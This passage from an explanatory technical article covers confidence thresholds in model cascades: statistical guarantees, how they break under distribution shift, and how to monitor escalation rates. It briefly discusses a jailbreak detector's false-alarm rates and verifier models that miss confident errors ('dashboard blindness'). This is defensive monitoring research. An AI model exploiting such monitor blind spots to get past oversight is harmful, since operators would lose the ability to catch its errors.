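By the end of January 2026, Waymo had introduced an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that vehicles there ask for confirmation less often. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that at the March hearing Waymo also described a system for dealing with the most important problems first and more training for its emergency hotline staff.

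Marking an area works much like lowering a confidence threshold for one known kind of shift. It shortens the queue because the vehicles decide more cases themselves. Whether this is safe depends on how often remote assistants used to tell a vehicle not to go, and Waymo didn't give that figure in its answer to the regulator about the power cut. It said only that the vehicles recognised dark traffic lights correctly in the vast majority of situations.

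Waymo has been reluctant to publish other figures too. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company first refused to tell the regulator how many stops there had been. Waymo released the number three weeks later. At the March hearing it declined to say how long stalled vehicles had blocked traffic, how many vehicles it has per assistant, or when it would increase its capacity to respond. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate how large a surge it could now handle.

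The city wants the regulator to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. This request became more urgent after Waymo vehicles contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, reported on proposed federal standards meant to stop driverless taxis from blocking emergency services.

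Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again on 18 November 2026, after several vehicles got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Crowds and deep water can stop a vehicle no matter how quickly an assistant answers, so neither incident proves that the 2025 backlog returned. But a marker for power cuts doesn't help on flooded streets, where vehicles need assistance for a different reason.

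## Do statistical guarantees on a threshold survive a shift?

Most statistical guarantees on a threshold don't survive a shift, because they cover new cases only if those cases come from the same source as the calibration set. They protect the operator against an unlucky calibration sample, which can make the threshold miss its target even when the inputs haven't changed. Some methods extend this protection to a new mix of inputs, but the operator must know how much more or less common each kind of input has become.

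### How a threshold gets a guarantee

Suppose an operator wants at most 3% of accepted answers to be wrong. If the operator sets the threshold where the error rate on the calibration set is exactly 3%, the true rate will be above 3% about half the time by chance. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a stricter test for a cascade of language models that predicts which of two texts people would prefer.

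The operator first chooses a target error $\alpha$, here 3%, and a failure probability $\delta$, here 10%. The procedure then has four steps:

1. List candidate thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient.
2. For the first candidate, count the calibration cases it accepts, $n$, and the wrong answers among them, $k$.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. This is the highest rate $R$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would still turn up with probability at least $\delta$:

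$$\hat R^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R)\le k)\ge \delta\}.$$

4. If the bound is within the target, move on to the next candidate. At the first failure, stop and use the last candidate that passed.

Here is the procedure on the invented validation set of 1,000 cases from the first section, with two more candidates filled in:

| Cases accepted | Wrong answers | Error rate | Upper bound | Within 3%? |
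|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 1.7% | yes |
| 650 | 10 | 1.5% | 2.4% | yes |
| 700 | 16 | 2.3% | 3.2% | no, so stop |
| 800 | 24 | 3.0% | 3.9% | not tested |

The simple method accepted 800 cases and escalated 20%, while the tested threshold accepted 650 and escalated 35%. A finer list of candidate thresholds would narrow the gap.

Testing many candidates normally makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, but the fixed order prevents this. The procedure can end on a threshold that is too lenient only if the first such candidate on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The operator can therefore state that, with probability at least 90%, the accepted error on new cases is at most 3%. The remaining chance of failure, at most 10%, comes from the random draw of the calibration set. If a hundred operators each used their own sample, up to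 ten of them on average would, without knowing it, have a threshold that is too lenient.

The strictest candidate threshold can pass only if it accepts enough cases. Even with no errors, it needs at least 76 accepted cases for the bound to fall below 3%, since $0.97^{76}$ is just under 0.1. If the list starts with a threshold that almost no case reaches, it fails at the first step.

In a cascade, the operator repeats the procedure at each tier, using only the calibration cases that earlier tiers escalated, and divides $\delta$ among the tiers. With two tiers, each is allowed a 5% chance of failure, so the chance that either fails is at most 10%. The cascade's accepted error is a weighted average of the tiers' errors, so it meets the target if every tier does.

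Jung and colleagues tested this on judgements of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people and a $\delta$ of 10%. They split the data at random 1,000 times, with 500 calibration cases each time. The cascade met the target in 90.8% of splits while judging 55.7% of the cases. GPT-4 with a threshold set by the simple method met the target in 47.5% of splits. With a threshold of 0.9, as if its confidence were perfectly calibrated, GPT-4 met it in 42.0%. The guarantee doesn't depend on which models the cascade contains, although the models tested here are now old.

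### A guarantee on the escalation rate

The same test can cap the number of escalated cases. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) built a cascade that looks for high-stakes conversations with a language model. A small probe reads the model's internal activity and scores every conversation. A second probe predicts how much a larger model would improve on that score, and the cascade escalates the conversation when the prediction is above a threshold.

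To test a threshold against the escalation budget, the operator can use the same binomial test but count escalations instead of errors, because each calibration case either goes to the larger model or doesn't. This test doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It starts with the threshold that escalates least and moves towards those that escalate more.

Pona and colleagues checked the guarantees on 500 random splits, allowing a failure probability of 10%:

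| Target | How they chose the threshold | Splits that missed the target |
|---|---|---|
| At most 30% escalated, strong second model | tested | 8.6% |
| At most 30% escalated, weak second model | tested | 6.6% |
| At least 80% accuracy, strong second model | tested | 5.6% |
| At least 80% accuracy, strong second model | untested | 43.6% |

The budget results improved to 3.0% and 4.0% when the researchers first discarded every threshold that was worse than another on both cost and accuracy. For the accuracy guarantee, the procedure found an acceptable threshold in only 66.0% of splits. Those thresholds escalated 45.2% of cases on average, compared with 20.8% for untested thresholds.

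Random splits contain no shift, because both parts come from the same pool, so they can't show whether a threshold will keep escalations within budget when the mix of inputs changes. Here the pool combined four datasets. With a budget of 20% and the strong second model, the cascade stayed within budget on average, but it escalated 31.8% of conversations about online harm and 31.5% of doctor–patient dialogues, compared with 8.0% of clinical notes and 7.5% of conversations involving software tools. If the traffic came to consist entirely of doctor–patient dialogues, the same threshold would exceed the budget by more than half.

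### Where the proofs rely on the old data

Cases are exchangeable if every order in which they could arrive is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. If spring and autumn bring different kinds of cases, a calibration set from spring followed by new cases from autumn does not meet it.

A short proof in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) depends on this condition. The paper's system makes doubtful claims in a long text vaguer rather than escalating them, for instance by giving a birth year instead of the exact date. A higher confidence threshold makes more claims vague. For each calibration claim, the researchers find the lowest threshold $\theta$ at which the system would have written something correct.

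Suppose there are 99 calibration claims, sorted by $\theta$, and one new claim. If all 100 are exchangeable, the new claim is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks (ignoring ties), so

$$P(\theta_{\text{new}} \le \theta_{(k)}) = \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

With $n = 99$ and $k = 95$, the probability is 95%, so an operator who sets the threshold at the 95th value gets a correct statement 95% of the time. This guarantee assumes that all ranks are equally likely, which is no longer true if new claims tend to need higher thresholds than the old ones did. The assumption is doubtful even without a shift, because claims about the same person are often right or wrong together.

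The procedure of Jung and colleagues requires independent draws from one source, which is a slightly stronger condition. The number of errors in the calibration set then follows a binomial distribution with the source's error rate, and the upper bound applies to that rate. After a shift, the bound still holds for the old source, but the operator now receives cases from a different one. Choosing a smaller $\delta$ or collecting more of the old cases doesn't help, since both only make the operator surer about the old error rate.

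### How far the error rate can rise

The largest possible damage depends on how far apart the old and new distributions are. One measure is the total variation distance, which *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$d = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

Let $P$ be the distribution of the calibration cases, including their correct answers, and $Q$ that of the new ones. Let $A$ be the event that a tier accepts a case and gets it wrong. No event can differ by more than $d$, so

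$$Q(A) \le P(A) + d.$$

If 5% of all cases used to be accepted and wrong, and $d$ is 0.10, that share can reach 15%. For that to happen, out of every 100 cases, the shift would have to replace 10 that the tier used to answer correctly with 10 that it accepts and gets wrong.

Accepted error can rise by more than $d$ because it is measured only over accepted cases, which make up a share $c$ of the total. If $c$ stays the same, the worst accepted error is $(P(A)+d)/c$. A tier that accepts 80% of cases with an accepted error of 5% gives 4 wrong answers in every 100 cases. A shift of 0.10 could raise that to 14, or 17.5% of accepted cases. A tier that accepts 20% of cases with the same accepted error gives 1 wrong answer in every 100 cases. The same shift could raise that to 11, or 55% of accepted cases. Escalating more cases reduces the total number of errors, but it also means a shift can push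 accepted error further above its target.

The same reasoning applies to the event that a score falls below the threshold. With $d = 0.10$, a 20% escalation rate could end up between 10% and 30%.

In practice nobody knows $d$. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating it impractical without the two probability densities, and uses other measures of distance instead. The worst case can also be far too pessimistic. If a forum's users switched from British to American spelling, old and new comments would be easy to tell apart and $d$ would be large, although the scores might hardly change. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound that uses only the distance between the model's errors before and after the change. That distance is never larger than the distance between the full data, and is often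 much smaller.

Their main result is a way to limit the damage when a distribution drifts over time. Conformal prediction, the family of methods to which the rank argument belongs, normally gives every calibration case the same weight. Barber and colleagues give older cases less. If $w_i$ is the weight of case $i$, between 0 and 1, and $d_i$ measures how much swapping it with the new case changes the distribution of the whole sequence, the loss in reliability is at most

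$$\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}.$$

For independent cases, $d_i$ is at most $2d - d^2$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between the distribution that case came from and the new case's distribution. Suppose 900 calibration cases date from before a change with $d = 0.2$, and 100 from after it. Each old case has a $d_i$ of at most 0.36. With equal weights, a 95% guarantee could lose up to 32 percentage points. If each old case had 0.01 times the weight of a recent one, the guarantee could lose at most 3 points, but the threshold would depend almost entirely on the 100 recent cases.

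Barber and colleagues tested this on records of electricity use in Australia, with prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The ordinary method's coverage fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while the weighted method's stayed close to it. The operator has to fix the weights before seeing the data. The weighted method and methods that update the threshold after every case also need recent cases with known answers, which don't exist on the first day of a sudden shift.

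### Thresholds moved from one dataset to another

The worst case is a poor guide to what usually happens, so researchers have measured how thresholds set on one dataset perform on another. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested a detector of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules). Thresholds set to give 5% false alarms on curated prompts gave between 11.6% and 27.2% on real users' prompts, depending on the language model. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real users' prompts gave fewer false alarms, so the small size of the calibration set (200 prompts) did not explain the gap.

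Goren and colleagues found a milder effect. They chose thresholds on LongFact, a set of open-ended questions about 38 subjects, and applied them to FactScore, which asks for biographies. The error rate roughly matched the targets, especially the stricter ones, though less closely than on LongFact. These results are averages over five models, so an individual model could have missed its target by more.

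Jung and colleagues also tested a shift by calibrating their judges on answers from one group of chatbots and evaluating them on answers from another. For targets between 75% and 90% agreement, the cascade met the target in 90.7% to 92.5% of splits, consistent with the guarantee that applies without a shift. At the 85% target, it judged 55.4% of cases, down from 63.2%.

A likely reason the results differ is how much of the task changed. Jung and colleagues kept the same website's questions and changed only which chatbots answered them. Goren and colleagues moved between two sets of encyclopaedic questions and checked both against Wikipedia. Curated instructions and real users' messages differ in style, length and purpose, and the detector gave the curated ones lower scores from the start.

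Transferred thresholds can also be too strict. The thresholds from a broad exam accepted none of the school science questions, so the system accepted no wrong answers but was useless on those questions.

### Reweighting the old cases

When only the mix of inputs has changed (covariate shift), an operator can correct for it by making the old cases count as if they came in the new proportions. The weight of an input $x$ is the density ratio,

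$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p$ is how common it was in the calibration data and $q$ is how common it is now. The accepted error at a threshold $t$ is then approximately

$$\hat R_w(t) = \frac{\text{total weight of accepted cases with wrong answers}}{\text{total weight of accepted cases}}.$$

The insurer has 1,000 labelled claims from an ordinary month. When flood claims rise from 10% to 30% of the total, each labelled flood claim gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each of the other labelled claims gets 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78.

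| | Accepted | Wrong | Weight | Accepted, weighted | Wrong, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other claims | 855 | 17 | 0.78 | 665 | 13.2 |
| Flood claims | 40 | 8 | 3 | 120 | 24.0 |
| Total | 895 | 25 | – | 785 | 37.2 |

The accepted error was 25/895, or 2.8%, in the ordinary month, and should be 37.2/785, or 4.7%, in the wet autumn. The insurer can calculate this before anyone checks any autumn claims, and can raise the threshold to return to a target of 3%.

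*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) turned this idea into a guarantee. Ordinary conformal prediction gives each of the $n$ calibration cases and the new case a share of $1/(n+1)$, which is where the rank argument comes from. The weighted version gives calibration case $i$ the share

$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)},$$

where $x$ is the new input. The argument still works because the cases are "weighted exchangeable". As *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) sets out, their joint density is a product of the weights and a function that ignores the order of the cases.

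The guarantee depends partly on the new case's own weight. If 99 calibration cases each have weight 1 and the new case has weight 6, the new case has 6/105 of the total weight, or 5.7%. The calibration cases have only the other 94.3%, so none of their values can support a 95% guarantee. A cascade using this method would have to escalate the case.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) adapts the weights to the decision whether to accept an answer. It calculates a number $E$ for each new case from the weighted errors among similarly confident calibration cases, and accepts the case if $E \ge 1/\alpha$. Let $L$ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The paper proves that the average of $L \times E$ on the new distribution is at most 1. Since $E$ is at least $1/\alpha$ whenever the system accepts,

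$$P(\text{accepted and wrong}) \le \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[L E] \le \alpha.$$

This limits wrong accepted answers as a share of all cases, the same quantity as in the total variation bound. It doesn't limit accepted error directly.

### When the weights are wrong or don't exist

Large weights make the estimate unreliable. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) derives a bound in which the margin for sampling error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. If a kind of claim rises from 0.1% to 10% of the total, each such claim gets a weight of 100. A calibration set of 1,000 claims contains about one, which would supply a tenth of the total weight.

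The harm depends on whether the large weights fall on accepted cases. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, simulated how many labelled cases a guarantee needs. In one family of simulations, that number closely followed how uneven the weights were among accepted cases, with a rank correlation of 0.936. It had almost no correlation with unevenness across the whole calibration set (0.026). A rare kind of claim that the tier escalates anyway therefore does little harm.

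The operator also has to know the weights. The insurer can count flood claims because its forms record the type of damage, but free text has no such field to count. An operator can instead estimate the weights, without any correct answers, by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and converting its probabilities. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* shows that estimated weights can work, but on an example with few input variables. For high-dimensional inputs, Barber and colleagues stress that the guarantee requires the weights to be known exactly or approximated well. Mistaken weights can do harm even when nothing has changed, because the weighted method then has no guarantee, while the ordinary method would have worked.

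Weighting fails completely for inputs that have no counterpart in the old data, because the density $p(x)$ is zero and the ratio doesn't exist. The formal condition, stated in *JAWS* (2022), is that the new input distribution must be absolutely continuous with respect to the old one, which means that any input that can occur now must have had some chance of occurring before.

The operator can't tell from the calculation when this condition fails. Suppose the wet autumn also brings landslides, which make up 10% of claims but don't appear in the calibration set. The first model accepts all the landslide claims and gets half of them wrong. The true error rate among accepted claims is then about 10%, but the weighted estimate stays at 4.7% because there are no labelled landslide claims to weight.

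The weights also don't account for a change in which answers are right for the same inputs. When the forum rewrites its rules, its users may keep writing the same comments. Every weight is then 1, and the method returns the old threshold. Label shift, where only the proportions of the correct answers change, is easier to handle. Barber and colleagues point to work that weights cases by their correct answer instead of their input. If abusive comments rise from 2% to 20%, each abusive comment in the old data gets a weight of 10. The operator must still find out the new share of abuse.

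### Abstaining under an arbitrary shift

Even if the shift could be anything, a system can keep its errors low by declining to answer. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study this in *Learning When to Stop* for an agent that imitates an expert. The agent has the expert's recorded actions from a training environment, but it has only records of the situations the expert passed through in the new environment, not the expert's actions there. The goal is for the agent to stop rarely in the training environment and to do nearly as well as the expert in the new one until it stops.

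One method starts with all the policies that match every recorded action. One of them acts, and a small group of the others serves as a check. The agent continues as long as the whole group would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. For example, two driving policies may both match every recording from dry roads, but only one brakes early on ice. The recordings don't show which is right, so the car should stop.

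The agent can meet the guarantee without being useful in the new environment. If the new situations have nothing in common with the old ones, even unlimited training data can't determine what the expert would do, and the agent has to stop at all of them. The detector behaved in much the same way on the unfamiliar rivers, where it flagged every day.

The proven bound also requires a lot of data. With a million possible policies and a 10% failure probability, the formula for the simplest case requires about 7 million recordings from each environment to keep both the stopping rate and the extra cost (as a share of the maximum) below 5%. The constants in such proofs are usually loose, so the method may need far fewer recordings in practice, but an operator who wanted the formal guarantee would have to collect the full number.

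Operators usually need a cascade to answer some minimum share of cases itself, since escalating everything would satisfy any error target. Liu and colleagues add this requirement and assume covariate shift with unknown weights but a known limit on how much more common any input can have become. They prove that no procedure can then reliably certify both the error target and the minimum share for every possible shift, however much data it has.

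A guarantee becomes possible again if the operator divides the inputs into groups in advance and assumes that only the groups' sizes change. In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure based on this assumption issued a guarantee in only 8. A similar procedure that was given the true weights issued guarantees in 583. All of these guarantees held. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction failed the combined requirement on error and share in 40 settings, though it was not designed to ensure a minimum share. Estimating the error and the share without a statistical test failed in 662.

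The number of labelled cases needed also rises steeply as the required share approaches the largest share achievable at the target error. In the simulations, halving the gap between the two shares roughly quadrupled the number of cases needed.

Liu and colleagues then tested their procedure on real data, going from SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia articles to NewsQA's questions about news articles. The procedure did not issue a guarantee. Their later analysis suggested that the largest share of questions the system could answer at the target error was below the required minimum. If so, more data of the same kind would not have changed the result.

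## What does the escalation rate reveal when it is monitored, and what does it hide?

A change in the escalation rate quickly shows that scores have moved relative to the threshold, but the rate can stay the same while accuracy falls. Most guarantees about a threshold no longer hold after the inputs shift, so operators need a way to detect shifts. The escalation rate is the easiest signal to monitor because operators can read it from the system's logs as soon as cases come in, without knowing the correct answers.

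### Setting a control band

Suppose a system handles 2,000 cases a day and normally escalates 10% of them. The daily rate varies by chance even when nothing has changed, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{2000}} = 0.0067,$$

or about 0.67 percentage points. A band of three standard deviations on either side runs from 8% to 12%, or from 160 to 240 escalated cases. Chance alone puts about one day in 370 outside it.

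This calculation assumes that cases arrive independently. If one customer uploads 300 similar forms, the system may escalate nearly all of them or nearly none, so the rate will vary more than the formula predicts. In the London breast-screening trial, recall rates varied widely from week to week for both people and software. It is therefore safer to measure the day-to-day variation over several quiet weeks and widen the band if necessary. Weekends need their own band if they bring different cases.

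The centre of the band should stay fixed until someone has looked into a change. If the operator reset it to the latest average every week, a rate that rose by 0.3 points a week would never trigger an alarm, even though it would go from 10% to more than 25% in a year.

### Slow drift and repeated checks

A control band is slow to catch small changes. If the rate rises from 10% to 11% and stays there, it has only about a 7% chance of exceeding 12% on any given day, so the alarm takes two weeks on average. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small excesses over several days. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) traces tests of this kind to Page's 1954 work.

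To detect a rise of one point, the operator subtracts 10.5 (the normal rate plus half the rise) from each day's rate $x_t$ and adds the result to a running total that never goes below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 10.5).$$

In this invented example, the alarm goes off when the total exceeds 2.5:

| Day | Escalation rate | Rate minus 10.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | −0.8 | 0 |
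| 2 | 11.2% | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 10.9% | +0.4 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 11.6% | +1.1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 10.3% | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 11.4% | +0.9 | 2.9 (alarm) |

The rate on every one of these days is inside the 8–12% band. By a standard approximation, this test detects a lasting rise to 11% in about six days on average, with a false alarm about once in 1,300 days. A second total, which adds $9.5 - x_t$ each day, detects falls. It is worth running too, because the image cascade escalated fewer images as it got worse.

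Any test that an operator repeats often enough will eventually give a false alarm. *Monitors*, part of the documentation for the Python library GLIDE, explains that if each check has a false-alarm probability of $\alpha$, the chance of at least one false alarm in $t$ independent checks is $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. A weekly test at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Even the three-standard-deviation band, checked daily, has a 63% chance. An operator who kept such a band for each of 20 customer groups would get about 20 false alarms a year. If real shifts happened two or three times a year, most alarms would be false. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this problem for monitors of rare events in general.

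Tests that are valid at any time limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often the operator looks. One way to build them is to imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the escalation rate has risen from 10% to 11%. Each escalated case multiplies the stake by 0.11/0.10 = 1.1, and each accepted case multiplies it by 0.89/0.90 ≈ 0.989. If the rate is still 10%, the bet is fair:

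$$0.10 \times \frac{0.11}{0.10} + 0.90 \times \frac{0.89}{0.90} = 1.$$

By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life to at most 5%, the operator waits until the stake reaches 20 before raising an alarm. If the rate is 11% from the start, that typically takes about 5,500 cases, or just under three days.

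But if the rate stays at 10% for a month before it rises, the stake shrinks to almost nothing, and the test needs another month to recover. CUSUM avoids this delay because its total never goes below zero. However, it has no lifetime limit on false alarms and will eventually produce one.

### Watching several thresholds at once

The escalation rate describes the scores at only one point, and a shift can change them elsewhere. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore check ten thresholds together. Their method works like this:

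1. Take a sample of normal inputs, without labels, and choose ten target acceptance rates spread evenly between 10% and just under 100%.
2. For each target, find a matching confidence threshold. Calculate a lower bound on the share of normal inputs that score at or above it, with at most a 1% chance that the bound is wrong.
3. In use, take a window of the most recent inputs and measure the share $\hat c_j$ that reaches each threshold.
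4. Wherever this share is below its bound $b_j$, record the shortfall. Average the shortfalls over all ten thresholds, counting the others as zero:

$$V = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \max(0,\; b_j - \hat c_j).$$

5. Raise an alarm if a t-test finds that $V$ is significantly above zero.

In one test, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs processed 1,000 pictures from outside its categories. At the threshold that normally accepts 90% of inputs, the acceptance rate stayed within its bound. It fell short by the most at the threshold that normally accepts about 40%. An operator who monitored only the first threshold, where the normal escalation rate is 10%, would have missed the shift.

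They then tested three networks on several kinds of shift, including noise, rotation and deliberately misleading images. The table compares their method with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the old and new distributions of the model's output probabilities. Each range covers the three networks. AUROC measures how well a method ranks shifted windows above normal ones.

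| Inputs in the window | AUROC, ten thresholds | AUROC, Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78–0.89 | 0.61–0.71 |
| 50 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.82–0.89 |
| 100 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.89–0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |

The ten-threshold method is most useful when there are few cases to judge by. It is also much faster, because it stores only ten thresholds and their bounds instead of the whole sample. Other detectors also generally improved with larger windows in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), a comparison of software tools on aerial images, and one common detector was weak on small windows.

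Bar-Shalom and colleagues' method counts only falls in acceptance, which is a serious gap for cascades. If a shift makes the model more confident, acceptance rises at every threshold and $V$ stays at zero. The gradually degraded images raised acceptance at the cascade's threshold. Adding an upper bound at each threshold would let the method detect such rises. The t-test is also only approximate, since it treats ten overlapping counts of the same cases as separate observations, and running it on every new window brings back the problem of repeated checks.

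### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator can detect a shift without knowing how much harm it has done. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates the error rate from the share of scores below a threshold. The operator picks the threshold so that, on labelled calibration data, this share equals the error rate. Suppose a model gets 150 of 1,000 calibration cases wrong. The threshold is then the score below which 150 of those cases fall. If 22% of next week's scores are below it, the estimated error rate is 22%.

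In effect, the method calculates an escalation rate at a threshold that the operator uses only for monitoring. It assumes only that the number of low-scoring cases stays equal to the number of wrong ones, not that they are the same cases.

On new collections of ImageNet-style photographs, the method's accuracy estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. The model's average confidence, used as the estimate instead, was off by 6.0 points, even after temperature scaling. The method did much worse when familiar categories contained new subtypes, with average errors between 6.6 and 18.3 points on four datasets.

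Garg and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can work for every shift, because the same new inputs can be consistent with different error rates. For example, suppose that 2% of the forum's comments are abusive, and that a certain kind of wording appears in 90% of abusive comments and 10% of acceptable ones. The wording then appears in 11.6% of all comments, and 84% of those comments are acceptable. A model with no other information therefore labels every comment acceptable and is wrong on 2%.

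Now the wording appears in 26% of comments. One explanation is covariate shift, in which the wording has become more popular but is as likely to be abusive as before. The model's error rate is then about 4%. The other is label shift, in which abuse has risen to 20% of all comments, and the error rate is 20%. The unlabelled comments look the same either way, so only labels or outside knowledge can show which is right.

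Later methods make better estimates but face the same limit:

- *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines the model's confidence with how widely its predictions are spread over the possible answers.
- Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, sample alternative versions of a model's last layer and measure how often they disagree with the model. The alarm goes off when the largest disagreement on new inputs is unusually high compared with that on familiar ones. The aim is to ignore shifts that do no harm, but the proof that it does so requires assumptions about the shift.
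- Weighted conformal test martingales, which *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes, adapt to mild covariate shifts and raise an alarm for harmful ones.

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrate separately for each predicted answer and combine several confidence scores. On three image-classification tasks, this reduced the average error of the accuracy estimates from 4.9 to 3.1 points. Separate calibration was especially helpful when the test images came only from the two rarest categories, where it cut the error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, but that is still far too large to rely on.

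They designed the method for changes in equipment, such as a new scanner. They say it works best when the meaning of the labels and the population stay the same and the mix of correct answers is similar. They recommend checking a small labelled sample if the link between confidence and correctness may have changed.

In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict, from a language model's uncertainty at each word, whether its answer is right. They tested nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten sets of science and mathematics questions. When they trained the classifier on one easy and one very hard set, its estimates of the model's accuracy on the other eight were off by an average of 3 to 15 points, depending on the model. Training on two sets of medium difficulty gave errors of 9 to 19 points, so an operator who can label only a few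 cases should include both easy and hard ones.

The estimates for a whole question set could be accurate even when the classifier was little better than chance at picking out individual wrong answers, because its mistakes averaged out. A score too poor for deciding which cases to escalate may therefore still be useful for monitoring. However, on real conversations graded by a stronger language model, the estimates followed the grades closely for only four of the nine models.

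### What a steady rate can hide

An overall rate can stay steady while two groups of cases change in opposite directions. Suppose the forum receives 1,600 English comments and 400 Spanish ones a day and escalates 10% of each. After a model update, it escalates 7% of the English comments and 22% of the Spanish ones:

$$1600 \times 0.07 + 400 \times 0.22 = 112 + 88 = 200.$$

That is still 10% of 2,000, so no band or CUSUM on the total can detect the changes, however sensitive it is. Separate bands, from about 7.8% to 12.2% for English and 5.5% to 14.5% for Spanish, would show both changes on the first day.

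Confident errors are harder to catch because they never reach the queue. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which describes a system that screens the work of AI agents, relates the escalation rate to three quantities: the share of answers that are wrong ($\pi$), the share of wrong answers that the system escalates ($r$) and the share of right answers that it escalates ($f$). The escalation rate is

$$\pi r + (1-\pi) f.$$

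If $\pi$ doubles while $r$ halves, $\pi r$ stays the same. Here is an invented example with 2,000 cases a day:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers escalated | 80 | 80 |
| Right answers escalated | 120 | 120 |
| Escalation rate | 10% | 10% |
| Escalated answers that reviewers correct | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong answers among the 1,800 accepted | 20 (1.1%) | 120 (6.7%) |

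The reviewers' work looks the same as before, even though accepted error has risen sixfold. A monitor based on the model's own uncertainty can't detect this rise, because it cannot react to words the model is confident about, whether they are right or wrong (*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, 2026).

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) analyses a system that keeps retraining while a cheap model, the verifier, decides which answers to escalate. Over time, a growing share of the remaining errors are ones the verifier can't recognise. The escalation rate then falls or stays steady, and the verifier estimates that nearly all accepted answers are correct, but true accuracy doesn't improve to match. The paper calls this "dashboard blindness", because the figures for cost and quality both come from the verifier.

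### Measures to track alongside the rate

The operator can calculate separate rates for each group and tier from the existing logs. In Grampian, separate rates for each mammography machine revealed the effect of the software upgrade. But rates for small groups are noisy. With 50 cases a day and a normal rate of 10%, a three-standard-deviation band extends to 23%, so the operator may need to pool a week's cases.

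The overturn rate, the share of escalated answers that reviewers change, helps show whether a longer queue is justified. Suppose reviewers normally overturn 80 of 200 escalated answers, or 40%, and the queue then doubles to 400. If they overturn about 160, the added answers need changing about as often as the usual ones. If they overturn only 90, the system is mostly escalating extra answers that were already right, perhaps because a new prompt has lowered the confidence scores.

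A low overturn rate doesn't prove accuracy, especially when the reviewer is another model. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a cheap model, JEV, judges which of two answers is better, and GPT-6 takes over when JEV's confidence is low. On one benchmark, JEV made 75 errors and GPT-6 made 15 of the same ones, so even escalating all 75 would have left a fifth uncorrected. Showing the second judge the first one's verdict can make their errors more alike, which is a reason to hide the verdict.

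To measure accepted error, someone has to check a random sample of accepted cases. In the example with confident errors, accepted error is the only one of these measures that would have changed. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* also predicts that spending part of the budget on random audits, and training on the errors they find, would reduce the errors the verifier misses. How many cases to audit and how to weight them are questions for recalibration.

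These measures are most useful together, because different causes change them in different ways. The table shows the typical pattern when only one thing has changed:

| Cause | First tier's escalation rate | Second tier's escalation rate | Overturn rate | Accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder cases, scores still reliable | up | up | same or up | same or up |
| First tier's scores drop for no good reason | up | down | down | down |
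| First tier's scores rise for no good reason | down | up | up | up |
| New errors that the first tier is confident about | same | same | same | up |

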